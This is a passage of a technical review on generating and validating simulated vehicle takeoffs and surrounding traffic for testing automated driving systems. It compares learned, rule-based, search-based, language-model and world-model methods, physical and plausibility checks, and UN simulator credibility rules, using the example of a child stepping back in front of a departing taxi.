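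The signals of Sharma and colleagues have 50 values per second, enough to capture driveshaft vibrations, but they do not start from standstill. The lowest motor speed on the test bench was 207 revolutions per minute, or about 3 km/h if the motor turns ten times per wheel turn. The researchers also removed 443 of the 1,098 windows because the character of the signal changed too much within 1.2 seconds, and signals change throughout a takeoff. Their model generates the strength of each frequency, and a separate method estimates its timing. The resulting curves had practically no correlation with those based on the true timing, which is a serious defect for software that responds to the shape of a jolt.

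Sharma and colleagues also compared their generative model with physical models on 32 test cases. The mean squared error was 181 for a simple physical model, 1.9 for the generative model and 0.5 for a hybrid, in which a large neural network corrects the same kind of physical model. They point out that industrial simulators are much better than their simple one. The hybrid looks like the better choice for takeoffs when the developer knows the vehicle's mass, gear ratio and stiffness, as a developer testing its own vehicle normally does.

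Other groups work with the messages that control units exchange over CAN, a car's internal network. *Diffusion-Based Generation and Imputation of Driving Scenarios from Limited Vehicle CAN Data* (2025) describes a diffusion model that uses a small number of long recordings to generate new laps of a test track and fill gaps in recorded ones. Vučinić, Hantschel and Kotschenreuther (2025), in *Synthetic On-Board Diagnostics Data Generation and Evaluation for Vehicle Diagnostic Testing*, generated diagnostic data that could extend a standard compliance test.

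### Searching through a physical model instead

SilGAN's gradient search needs a generator through which it can calculate gradients, which can be a neural network or a program made of physical equations. Zeiseweis, Brügge and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, built such a program to simulate a route, a driver and a vehicle. They replaced its hard switches with smooth curves so that a small change in an input always produces a small change in the output. They use it to generate energy data that do not reveal where real people drove. A search program adjusts the start and end points, the driver's aggressiveness, the length of the detour and the choice of vehicle until the simulated energy consumption matches that of a recorded trip.

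A developer could use the same technique to steer a takeoff into a branch of the vehicle's control software. The search would vary mass, slope and pedal position instead of a latent code, so an engineer could read the result directly, for example as a 14-tonne bus on a 6% slope. The signals would at least obey the equations, whereas SilGAN's signals may not. The simulation by Zeiseweis and colleagues would need changes first, because its vehicles slow to a creep at traffic lights and stop signs instead of stopping. A developer would also have to model the slipping clutch, the hardest part of the takeoff.

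### Knowing what the software should have done

A generated takeoff provides an input for the software but not the correct reaction to it. When *agg_to* returns 1, someone has to decide whether the takeoff really was aggressive. Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of generated maneuvers.

Recent work uses language models to automate tests of vehicle functions. *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which Parthasarathy co-wrote, describes the automated testing of more than 100 interfaces through which outside applications read and control these functions. *Req2Road* (2026), from Mercedes-Benz, presents a method in which language models pick out the signals and rules in a system's written requirements and turn them into test scripts. The researchers tried this on a system that detects children left in a car, running the scripts both in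 a virtual environment and on a real vehicle.

A developer could combine such scripts with generated signals. For example, a language model can turn the requirement that the parking brake must not release while a door is open into an automatic check, which the developer can run on every generated takeoff. The generated signals would have to include the door and the parking brake, which SilGAN's do not.

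## Generating the traffic around the vehicle

A takeoff test also needs people and other vehicles around the test vehicle. Developers can take their movements from recordings, rules, learned models or a search for failures. They can also describe a situation in words, or use a world model to generate camera and lidar data along with the movements. Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues (2025) note in *Scenario Factory 2.0* that recordings are realistic but limited to what happened, learned models are realistic but hard to control, and rules are easy to control but less realistic.

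One case shows how the methods differ. A taxi is waiting at a crossing. A child has just crossed and is standing on the kerb, 1 metre beyond the taxi's path. When the light turns green, the taxi accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, and the child walks back at 3 km/h, 2 metres ahead of the bumper's starting position, to fetch a dropped toy.

The child enters the taxi's path 1.2 seconds after turning round, and the bumper reaches the child's line 2 seconds after the taxi starts. With the brakes assumed earlier, the taxi can still stop if the child enters its path within about 1.6 seconds of the start. The hard case is therefore a child who turns round between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds after the start, because the ADS has to react before the child is in its path. If the child turns round later, the bumper has already passed by the time the child reaches the path. A useful generator has to make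 the child turn back within this 0.4-second window.

### Varying a recorded event

The simplest method takes a recorded movement and changes a few numbers. Klischat (2023), in *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles*, shifts road users along their original paths with the formula

position at time t = original position + p₁ + p₂ × t + p₃ × t² / 2

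where p₁ moves the starting point, p₂ changes the speed and p₃ adds an acceleration. Klischat applies it to vehicles, but it works for pedestrians too. Suppose a recorded child leaves the taxi's path at 3 km/h. If p₃ is −0.5 metres per second squared, the child stops 0.7 metres beyond the path and is back at its edge after 3.3 seconds. An engineer can then adjust p₁ until the return falls within the 0.4 seconds that matter.

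The method can therefore produce this case from any recording of a child crossing, but only if somebody thinks of a child who turns back. The simulated child would also still face its original direction, so it would appear to glide backwards on camera unless the engineer rotates its body.

As with replayed drives, the bigger weakness is that people on fixed tracks don't react to the tested vehicle. Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing*, tried to reproduce 18 situations from NHTSA's catalogue of events just before two-vehicle crashes. Fixed tracks started by triggers were enough for only four. In the other 14, the other vehicle has to adapt its path or speed to the tested one. For example, a parked car that pulls out on a fixed track may hit the side of the tested vehicle, or leave so much room that nothing happens.

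Replayed road users do not react to the tested vehicle. This matters little for a child who is looking for a toy and probably ignores the taxi, but it matters more for an adult who sees the taxi creep forward and stops. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) proposes replaying the recording until the tested vehicle deviates significantly from the recorded driver, then switching the other road users to simulated behavior. In a takeoff, this switch could come almost at once. If the recorded driver set off after one second and the tested vehicle waits for two, simulated behavior takes over just as the child is about to turn round, so the result depends on how realistically the simulated child behaves.

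### Simulating traffic with behavioral rules

In agent-based simulation, every road user follows rules and responds to the others. The engineer supplies a map, starting positions, destinations and settings for each driver. Finkeldei and colleagues use a rule for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a × the smaller of 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ and 1 − (s* / s)²

Here a is a comfortable acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. For a stationary car, s* is a fixed minimum, say 2 metres. While the car ahead is 2 metres away, the formula gives zero acceleration. Once the gap has grown to 4 metres, the car accelerates at 75% of a. A queue at a light therefore moves off car by car without being scripted. In the child's case, this rule controls the car behind the taxi, which starts to follow and then has to stop when the taxi brakes.

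Finkeldei and colleagues also let the user choose how closely a simulation follows a recorded scenario. In the closest mode, each vehicle enters at its recorded time, position and speed, and the rules then control it. In the loosest, the simulator keeps only the amount of traffic between each entry and exit. The closest mode is useful after a failure, when engineers want to know whether a software change also works in similar situations.

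Queiroz and colleagues built a more flexible simulated driver. A decision tree chooses a maneuver, such as following, stopping or merging in front of another car. A planner then computes many possible paths, each 2 to 5 seconds long, and discards those that leave the lane, cause a collision or require too much acceleration. It chooses the remaining path with the lowest weighted sum of delay, discomfort and closeness to obstacles. A tester can request a dangerous merge by setting a small target gap.

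This driver could represent all 18 pre-crash situations except one variant, in which a parked car joins the traffic by making a U-turn. In another situation, the simulation ran correctly only after the researchers changed the map. The situations that worked account for about 49% of all crashes involving light vehicles in NHTSA's statistics.

Queiroz and colleagues then compared the simulated driver with real ones, using drone recordings from a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada. They replaced one vehicle at a time in 100 recorded situations, including cars pulling away on green. The average distance between the simulated and the real car was 4.27 metres with standard settings and 1.24 metres after calibration. But they calibrated each simulated driver on the drive it then had to reproduce, copying the real driver's reaction time and average speed, for example. The 1.24 metres therefore measures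 how closely the model can fit a known driver, and the 4.27 metres is a better estimate of its error with an unknown one. In the worst case, calibration increased the distance by 1.9 metres. The real driver had accelerated hard on green and then slowed for no apparent reason, a kind of takeoff that a taxi waiting behind has to handle.

Rules mostly produce safe traffic because they are designed to make simulated drivers avoid collisions. Klischat found that scenarios from the traffic simulator SUMO are typically uncritical. Pedestrians are another gap. In the Waterloo comparison, they only moved along their recorded tracks.

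*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated pedestrian that estimates the speed of nearby cars from noisy observations. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses between stopping, walking, running and stepping back, and it moves after a delay of about 0.35 seconds. Wang and colleagues trained it by trial and error in CARLA, with rewards that balance safety, progress, waiting and effort. It reproduces ten behaviors known from studies of real pedestrians, including giving up a crossing and retreating from danger. Of the eight earlier models or groups of models they compared, one could abandon a crossing and another could run back, but none could do both.

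This model could produce a case similar to the child's without being given that case. A simulated pedestrian who has cleared the taxi's lane might notice a fast car in the next lane and step back in front of the departing taxi. The pedestrian would not come back for a toy, because its only goal is to reach the other side. Its eyes are also 1.6 metres above the ground, too high for a small child. An engineer would have to add both the child's height and a reason to return.

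### Learning traffic from recordings

Researchers can train a neural network on recorded traffic instead of writing rules. The network receives a map and the last few seconds of each road user's movement, and generates what each one does next. Many of these networks are diffusion models, which work step by step, like those that generate vehicle signals. To get dangerous traffic from a model trained on ordinary driving, engineers use a program that shifts the movements slightly after each step towards a goal, such as a small distance between two cars.

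*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes steering selected vehicles into aggressive cut-ins and sudden braking this way. The same model can plan the tested vehicle's route. A developer who used it for both would probably miss some failures, because any gap in the training data would affect both the planner and the traffic that tests it. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) warns that steering many road users at once takes more computation and can produce physically inconsistent movements.

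*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) produces the movements in one step instead of 100. Its network uses about 3 seconds of history to generate accelerations and turning rates for the next 5.2 seconds, and a vehicle model converts them into paths. A program then adjusts the selected vehicles' movements in 30 small steps, bringing them closer to other vehicles while keeping them on the road. The simulation runs the first half second, and the process repeats from the new positions.

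They tested this on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. The table gives the results with five vehicles selected for steering.

| Model | Scenes with a collision | Time vehicles spent off the road | Average distance from the recorded end position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion, without steering | 48% | 4.3% | 7.1 m |
| Diffusion, with steering | 46% | 1.0% | 6.6 m |
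| One step, without steering | 49% | 2.0% | 5.3 m |
| One step, with steering (RiskFlow) | 46% | 0.9% | 5.2 m |

RiskFlow took 49 seconds per scene, while three diffusion models took between 1.7 and 18 minutes. It also kept vehicles on the road better. The table does not support Li and colleagues' view that a high collision rate is a sign that the method can create danger on request. Without any steering, the models had collisions in almost half of the scenes. Collisions are extremely rare in ordinary driving, so most of these are probably model errors. Steering the diffusion model towards danger alone, without the instruction to stay on the road, lowered the share of scenes with collisions from 48% to 33%. The measure also counts collisions that do not involve the vehicle under test.

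RiskFlow generates only vehicles. If a similar model included pedestrians, steering could make a child turn back into the taxi's path without a recording of a child doing so. A program that rewards a small distance to the taxi would turn the child round as soon as it had left the taxi's path, since that is the shortest way back. But the program would draw the child to the taxi rather than to a toy, so the child might follow the taxi down the street.

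In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian on near misses instead of ordinary driving. They used 336 real near misses that drones had recorded at city junctions. Both then continued to learn by trial and error in CARLA, where the trained behavior took over whenever a collision was less than 5 seconds away. The researchers generated 198,157 encounters. The simulated movements deviated from the real ones by 7 centimetres on average, and people who compared generated and real encounters could not tell them apart.

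That is about 590 generated encounters for every real near miss, so the number of encounters is a poor measure of their variety. They all take place at two locations, with four crossing directions at each. The driver and the pedestrian also learned to get out of each other's way. A test of an ADS would keep only the pedestrian, who might well step back to escape a car. The test would need another source for pedestrians who step back without noticing the car.

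### Searching for failures

A search program keeps changing a scenario in whatever direction makes it harder for the tested vehicle. Klischat measures difficulty by the drivable area, meaning all the places the vehicle could reach at a given moment without leaving the road or hitting anybody. The program looks for values of p₁, p₂ and p₃ for every other road user that minimize

sum over time of (drivable area − target area)²

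where the target is a fraction of the area the vehicle would have on an empty road. The method is called particle swarm optimization. It starts with a population of candidate scenarios and repeatedly moves them towards the best ones found so far. In between, the program corrects candidates in which the other vehicles collide with one another. It aims for scenarios in which some drivable area remains, so the tested vehicle should always have a way out.

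Klischat optimized 1,402 scenarios, each 3.4 seconds long, using traffic from SUMO on 576 road layouts in 46 cities. In most scenarios, the drivable area fell to between 20% and 30% of its original size. In an earlier test on a laptop processor, the search took 22 minutes for a junction with three other vehicles and 3.4 hours for a motorway with 13.

The calculation covers everything a vehicle could physically do, so developers can use the same scenarios to compare different systems. But a small drivable area is a poor measure of difficulty for a takeoff, because a stationary taxi nearly always has the safe option of staying where it is. A child 2 metres ahead removes almost all the drivable area, yet the correct decision is simple for any software that has detected the child. The method also gives the planner everyone's exact position, so it cannot test whether the software detects the child.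 A better measure for takeoffs would be the time between the child visibly turning round and the last moment when braking still helps.

Klischat uses a tree search to find failures of one particular system. The tester describes a sequence of situations and a failure, such as a collision. The program then tries actions for the other road users, observes how the tested software responds and follows the most promising branches. It skips actions that would make the described sequence impossible. Finkeldei and colleagues report that the search finds failures more often than shrinking the drivable area but usually takes longer.

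Reinforcement learning also uses the tested vehicle's reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) let a program change the surroundings of a simulated car step by step. After each change, the car drives on for a while, and the program receives a reward for bringing the car closer to breaking its requirements. Over many attempts, the program learns which changes lead to failures.

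One study tested a driving system that uses a single neural network on six roads in CARLA, and compared two ways of handling several requirements at once. Averaging the rewards into one number led to more severe failures. Keeping the rewards separate and varying their weights led to more failures and more varied ones. Which method worked better also depended on the requirements being combined.

The choice of requirements matters for takeoffs too, because a search that rewards only collisions would miss an ADS that never moves off.

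Search is the best of these methods at getting the timing right. The dangerous window, 0.4 seconds here, depends on the ADS. It is shorter for software that reacts to the child's turning body than for software that waits until the child is in the road. An engineer does not know the window in advance, but a search program would move toward it because the collisions happen there. The program can do this only if one of its available actions makes the child turn back.

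Without further constraints, such a search also produces pedestrians who behave as no real person would. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, one pedestrian model designed to provoke collisions reproduces none of the ten behaviors they looked for. The search program would count a collision with a child sprinting backwards under the bumper as a success, but the developer would learn very little from it.

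### Describing the situation in words

A language model can turn a sentence into simulator code, as in the tests by Chandra Shekar and Arab, or into instructions for another generator. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) lists LD-Scene, in which a language model guides a diffusion model to generate dangerous situations. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists systems in which several language models edit a scene together.

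For the takeoff, the input could be "a child who has just crossed the road steps back into it as the taxi moves off". The language model does not need a recording of such an event, and it could probably suggest the case unprompted. Its training texts describe many children who run after balls, so an engineer can ask it for twenty reasons why somebody might return to a crossing and get a useful list.

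The weak point is that the language model has to choose the walking speed, distance and timing, because the sentence doesn't contain them. If it writes code in which the child turns round one second after the taxi starts, the bumper has already passed when the child reaches the path, so the taxi never has to brake and the result would look like a pass. It would be better to use the language model for the sequence of events and to vary the timing parameters systematically.

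Engineers can also create tests without programming or using a language model. *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (Abouelazm, Mahmoud et al., 2025) presents a graphical tool for CARLA in which the user picks part of a map and places road users on it. The tool can also choose the road users, their behavior and the weather at random. Random choice is a slow way to find the case of the child who turns back. Even if the tool offered this behavior and the child turned back at a random moment within ten seconds, the turn would fall within the critical 0.4 seconds in only about 4% of tests.

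### World models that generate sensor data

All the methods so far produce movements. A simulator like CARLA can render these movements as camera and lidar data, but it uses ready-made 3D models of people and streets. World models generate the images directly.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). It is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model of interactive 3D environments, which was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data that match Waymo's own sensors. Engineers control it through the car's driving, the layout of the scene (including the traffic lights and the movements of other road users) and text. Waymo shows simulated encounters with a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo taxi's sensors would have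 recorded. Wayve, a British developer of automated driving, and the chipmaker Nvidia have also built world models for driving.

Waymo can take a recorded drive in which the taxi yielded and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead, which is particularly useful for testing takeoffs. For example, engineers could take a real takeoff in which the taxi waited for a child on the kerb, make the simulated taxi set off at once and use the layout control to send the child back into the road. Older methods that reconstruct a street from recorded images fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera saw the street from there.

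A world model could therefore generate this case even if its training data didn't include it, and unlike the search over drivable areas, it could also test whether the ADS detects the child. But the sensor data it would have to simulate accurately are probably the kind it was trained on least. Few videos show a child 2 metres from a car's sensors, and Waymo's own recordings of departing taxis can contain very few such cases. If the simulated lidar shows the crouching child more clearly than real lidar would, the ADS could detect the child in simulation but miss one on the street.

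There is no public evidence on this point. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The tests by Cui and colleagues showed that a developer also has to check whether a world model produced the requested scene, here a child who turns round at the right moment. Long simulations need more computation to keep the images stable. Waymo has built a more efficient variant for these, but a takeoff lasts only a few seconds.

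### Choosing a method

The methods work best together. In the example of the returning child, a language model could propose reasons why the child comes back, and an engineer could write the sequence of movements. A search program could then find the dangerous timing for the ADS under test, and a world model could turn the worst cases into camera and lidar data.

The generated maneuvers don't show how often a child really steps back, so the developer has to weight the tests by exposure to turn a failure rate among generated children into a collision rate. A learned model that has collisions in half of its scenes is far too inaccurate to estimate rates directly, even though an unsteered model is the most natural choice for this because it is supposed to reproduce ordinary traffic.

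| Method | Returning child without a recording of one? | Filling a known gap | Finding unknown failures | Estimating a rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varying recorded events | Yes, if an engineer thinks of it | Good, and the cheapest | Poor, stays close to the recording | Possible if the parameter values occur as often as in real traffic |
| Simulation with rules | Only with a pedestrian model that can return | Good when others must react | Limited, since the rules avoid danger | Suitable for traffic flow, poor for collisions |
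| Learned traffic models | Possibly, with steering | Moderate, hard to control | Moderate, but many collisions are errors | Promising in principle, too inaccurate so far |
| Search for failures | Yes, if turning back is an available action | Good for finding the timing | Best | Unsuitable without weighting |
| Language models | Yes, and they may suggest it | Good for the sequence of events, poor for the numbers | Useful for ideas | Unsuitable |
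| World models | Yes, through layout or text | Best when the question is whether the ADS detects the person | Promising, with little public evidence | Unsuitable so far |

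## Checking generated maneuvers before using them

Some generated maneuvers could never happen on a street. If the ADS fails such a test, engineers may spend days on a problem that does not exist. If it passes, the test raises the coverage figure without proving anything. A developer can screen maneuvers by calculating whether the movement is physically possible, comparing it with recorded traffic and working out whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision. The developer also has to show that its simulator predicts what the real vehicle would do. Doing the checks in this order saves money, since a program can check the physics of thousands of takeoffs in seconds, while a comparison with the real vehicle takes a test track and a crew.

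### Physical possibility

Speed and distance have to agree. A vehicle that starts from rest and reaches speed v after distance d must at some moment have had an acceleration of at least

a = v² / (2d)

A generated takeoff that reaches 10 km/h after half a metre needs an acceleration of at least 7.7 metres per second squared. Very few road cars can do that, and Sokolov and colleagues penalize their generated trips for accelerations above 4 metres per second squared.

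On a bad road, tyre grip sets a lower limit. If μ is the friction between tyre and road, s the share of the vehicle's weight on the driven wheels and g the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), then roughly

greatest acceleration = g × (μ × s − slope)

A taxi with half its weight on the driven wheels can reach 3.9 metres per second squared on flat, dry asphalt (μ about 0.8) and 3.3 up a 6% slope. On ice (μ about 0.1), it can reach 0.5 on the flat and cannot climb the slope. A generator that draws slope, road surface and acceleration independently will therefore produce impossible takeoffs in which each value looks normal on its own.

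For a bus, the program can also check engine speed against the selected gear, even while the clutch slips. A slipping clutch can pull the bus forward only if the engine side turns faster than the gearbox side. If the engine turns more slowly than the gearbox while the bus speeds up on a flat road, the generated takeoff is wrong, whatever the load.

People have physical limits too. A child walking at 3 km/h would need an acceleration of almost 17 metres per second squared, well above gravity, to reverse direction within a tenth of a second. Reversing in 0.6 seconds would take 2.8 metres per second squared, which is believable.

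### Plausibility against recorded traffic

A physically possible maneuver may still be one that no driver makes, so engineers compare the distribution of some quantity in the generated maneuvers with its distribution in recordings. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) used two measures to compare simulated drivers with real ones in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares shares, such as the shares of drivers who swerved left, swerved right or crashed, and is zero when the shares are identical. The Wasserstein distance compares measured values such as response times. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between paired values after both lists are sorted.

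Suppose five recorded pedestrians stepped out 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 3.0 seconds after the light changed, and five generated ones did so after 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 seconds. Four pairs match and the last differs by one second, so the distance is 0.2 seconds. The distance is small even though the generated set lacks the late pedestrian, the only one who would step out after an ADS that waits two seconds had set off. Among 1,000 pedestrians, the same loss would change the distance by a thousandth of a second.

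There is no general threshold for the distance between generated and recorded maneuvers, but testers can get a sensible one by randomly splitting the recordings into two halves and measuring the distance between them. A generator fails this check if its maneuvers are much further from the recordings than the halves are from each other. If they are much closer, the generator has probably copied its training data.

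Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated road users, works on a related principle. A model receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark uses these versions to estimate how probable the real continuation was for features such as speed, distance to other road users and collisions, then combines the results into one score between 0 and 1. The score is useful for choosing a generator, but it can't show that an individual maneuver is fit to use, and a model that never produces a child who turns back would score almost as well.

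### Whether anyone could have avoided the collision

A test is of little use if no driver, human or automated, could have passed it. Waymo leaves such cases out of its collision avoidance tests. For takeoffs, a developer can start by calculating how far the vehicle travels before it stops. The table gives this distance for cases where somebody steps into the vehicle's path just as it starts to move, assuming that the vehicle brakes at 7 metres per second squared once it begins to slow.

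| Acceleration | Slows after 0.3 s (instant reaction) | Slows after 1.0 s | Slows after 1.4 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.02 m | 0.27 m | 0.53 m |
| 1 m/s² | 0.05 m | 0.57 m | 1.12 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.12 m | 1.29 m | 2.52 m |

If a pedestrian is 0.8 metres ahead and the vehicle accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, a driver who brakes after one second stops in time, but one who brakes after 1.4 seconds does not. At 2 metres per second squared, both drivers hit the pedestrian, though an instant reaction would still prevent the collision. This last case is still a fair test of the ADS, because the ADS set the higher acceleration. A takeoff check should therefore start before the brake releases, when the vehicle can still wait. Almost every case then has a solution, except when nothing could have revealed the person before the vehicle moved or when a person walks into a stationary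 vehicle.

The two human response times come from the model behind ReD, the successor to NIEON that Waymo now uses to assess its software. Schumann and colleagues describe a simulated driver that perceives only how large another car appears and how fast that apparent size grows, not the car's exact position and speed. From this the model generates many possible futures, favouring those in which the other driver obeys the rules. As long as events fit the current plan, the simulated driver keeps to it. When they don't, a quantity called surprise builds up, and once it reaches a threshold the driver looks for a new plan. The model samples a limited number of plans and picks the one that best combines keeping its speed, staying in its lane, braking and steering gently, and avoiding a collision.

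In one simulated case, the car ahead braked suddenly. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive it, the surprise took another 0.6 to build up, and moving a foot between pedals took 0.2, for a total of 1.4 seconds. With shorter gaps to the car ahead, response times settled at about one second.

The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's lane at an intersection. The model's median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about drivers, though all three conflicts involve only one other car, which does not react.

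ReD is less suitable for deciding that a collision was unavoidable, because it is designed to reproduce human limits. In one conflict, an oncoming car drifted straight at the driver, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When it could consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. At the intersection, a version that did not expect the other car to give way avoided nearly every collision. A crash by the reference driver therefore means that a careful human might well have crashed too. A developer that discards every such test would lose cases that an ADS should pass if it plans quickly and does not assume other cars will give way. It would be better to keep these tests and label them as harder than the human standard.

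The published model would need more work to cover takeoffs. Its simulated driver is always already moving, and there are no pedestrians. It predicts the motion of other road users with equations for a vehicle, but a child, unlike a vehicle, can stop and turn round within one step. The researchers also wrote the rules for what the driver expects separately for each conflict. For a green light, somebody would have to decide whether the driver expects people to have left the crossing. If so, the reference driver will set off early and be slow to notice a latecomer, much like the Cruise software.

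The model could help with this decision because it gives plans extra credit for producing information. This credit hardly mattered in the three conflicts, but it does matter when something blocks the view. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposed the earlier Waymo model of how drivers manage uncertainty, on which this one builds. The newer model should produce behavior such as creeping forward to see past a parked van before committing. But the published tests cover only the reaction once a conflict has begun, so they do not yet support Waymo's claim that ReD can also anticipate one. The research code has a non-commercial licence, so another company could use it for a scientific comparison but would presumably need Waymo's permission to use it in approving its own vehicles.

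### Whether the simulator predicts the real vehicle

The usual way to check a simulator is to run the same scenario in it and on a test track. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues, in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, did this at Daimler Truck with the production software that brakes a lorry in emergencies and protects pedestrians beside it when it turns. They required each pair of runs to have the same results (whether there was a collision, a warning or automatic braking) and similar movements. They ran each scenario only once in the simulator, since repeating it would have changed almost nothing.

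| Scenario | Track runs | Same results | Same results and similar movements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lorry approaches a stationary car at motorway speed | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| The same, with a deliberate sensor error in the simulator | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Lorry turns right across a pedestrian's path | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The second row shows most clearly why movements should be compared. The researchers falsified the simulated distance to the car ahead, so the lorry braked too early. Every warning and braking stage still occurred and there was no collision, so a simulator with a faulty sensor model would have passed a comparison of results alone.

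The failed run in the third row is more worrying. In one track run, the lorry did not brake for the pedestrian and the driver had to, but in the simulator the lorry braked. Reisgys and colleagues treat the mismatches as a sign of how much track tests vary, which is fair, but here the simulator made the lorry look safer than it was. One miss in three runs is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. A simulator that gives the same result every time cannot show this rate, so the developer has to measure it on the track or build the variation into the simulation.

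The thresholds for "similar" came from the track runs. The researchers measured how much these runs differed from one another and set the limit so that, with 95% confidence, 95% of such differences would fall below it. The position limit was 2.4 (presumably metres) in the first scenario and 6.7 in the turning one. Three track runs give only three differences, and having fewer differences means the limit must be higher to reach the same confidence. A developer that repeats its track tests less often therefore makes it easier for its simulator to pass, which is the wrong incentive. The researchers call a single matched pair only a preliminary step and require repeated runs both on the track and in the simulator before they speak of validation.

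A limit of several metres would be useless for a takeoff in which the pedestrian is 2 metres away. The method also lines up the two runs by the lorry's position, not by time. If the simulated vehicle set off half a second late, its path would still match perfectly. A pedestrian walking at 4 km/h would be 0.56 metres out of place, but the position measure gives this error half weight, so it would add only 0.28 metres. For takeoffs, developers should compare the runs at the same points in time.

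In the BMW-funded dissertation *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, Wagner turns a measured test drive into a scenario, simulates it and compares how soon the system reacted in the drive and in the simulation. Wagner then generates 500 variations of the scenario and calculates the risk in each. This applies the local cross-verification that Wagner and colleagues proposed in 2019. The dissertation also shows where a model of perception errors would fit in.

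Re-simulation runs the real software on data from a real road, and a track crew can repeat a case until the variation between runs is clear. But tests of other cases don't help much with a generated maneuver that is far from anything anyone has driven. If a search program finds that the worst case is a child who turns back 0.6 seconds after the start, the developer should have a dummy do the same on the track, and trust simulations of similar cases only if the track result agrees with the simulated one.

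The comparison is also limited to errors in the parts that the simulator replaces and the software then uses. Groenewald, Dhadyalla and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certifying a Synthetic Environment for CAV Validation and Verification* that a simulator can feed in its data at several points, from the sensor to the finished data package. A developer that supplies a finished list of objects has tested the decision to move off, but not whether a lidar would have detected the child.

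### What the UN rules require of a simulator

In 2019 Groenewald and colleagues saw no structured method for validating automated vehicles in simulators. The UN rules of June 2026, now called UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, introduce a general one. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a testing credibility framework that requires manufacturers to show that their simulators, track tests and road tests are credible. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, would have manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

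The simulator's declared scope also limits the assessor. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for explaining the draft, allows virtual confirmatory tests, which should stay within the scope and capability of the tools. A manufacturer might declare its simulator valid for takeoffs on slopes up to 4%, with people at least 1 metre from the bumper. An assessor who wanted to test with a person at 0.8 metres, where the monitored zone in Regulation 159 begins, would then have to do so on a track.

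The rules probably contain no figure for how far a simulated takeoff may differ from a real one. According to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance already has an annex of UNECE principles for judging a virtual toolchain, which divide credibility into capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. These headings are sensible, but a manufacturer still has to choose and defend the numbers for accuracy.

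A draft guidance document covers simulation credibility and adds no new obligations, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The working party on automated vehicles asked for it to go to a vote in March 2027 (UNECE, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Regulation 185 could take effect at the end of January, so the first applicants may have to manage without the final guidance.

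In May 2026, a workshop discussed how to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules, and most participants wanted to reuse the text on automated driving. They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, among other things, according to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on advanced testing methods, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports.

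### Where takeoffs are hard to simulate

Reisgys and colleagues compared runs that began with a lorry already moving, and Wagner and colleagues re-simulated a drive at 100 km/h. Neither result can be carried over to a vehicle that is just starting to move. There are four reasons to expect simulators to be weaker at takeoff, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

The best documented problem is that sensors miss people less than a metre away, but the evidence comes from real sensors, such as the ultrasonic ones on lorries and the Cruise car's lidar. Simulators probably reproduce these misses badly, though this is an inference, because engineers tune sensor models mainly on objects at ordinary driving distances, where a leg doesn't fill half the image. A crew could test this by placing a dummy at 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 metre and comparing what the real and simulated sensors detect.

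Tyre slip at very low speed is a problem of arithmetic. The usual definition is

slip = (wheel speed − vehicle speed) / vehicle speed

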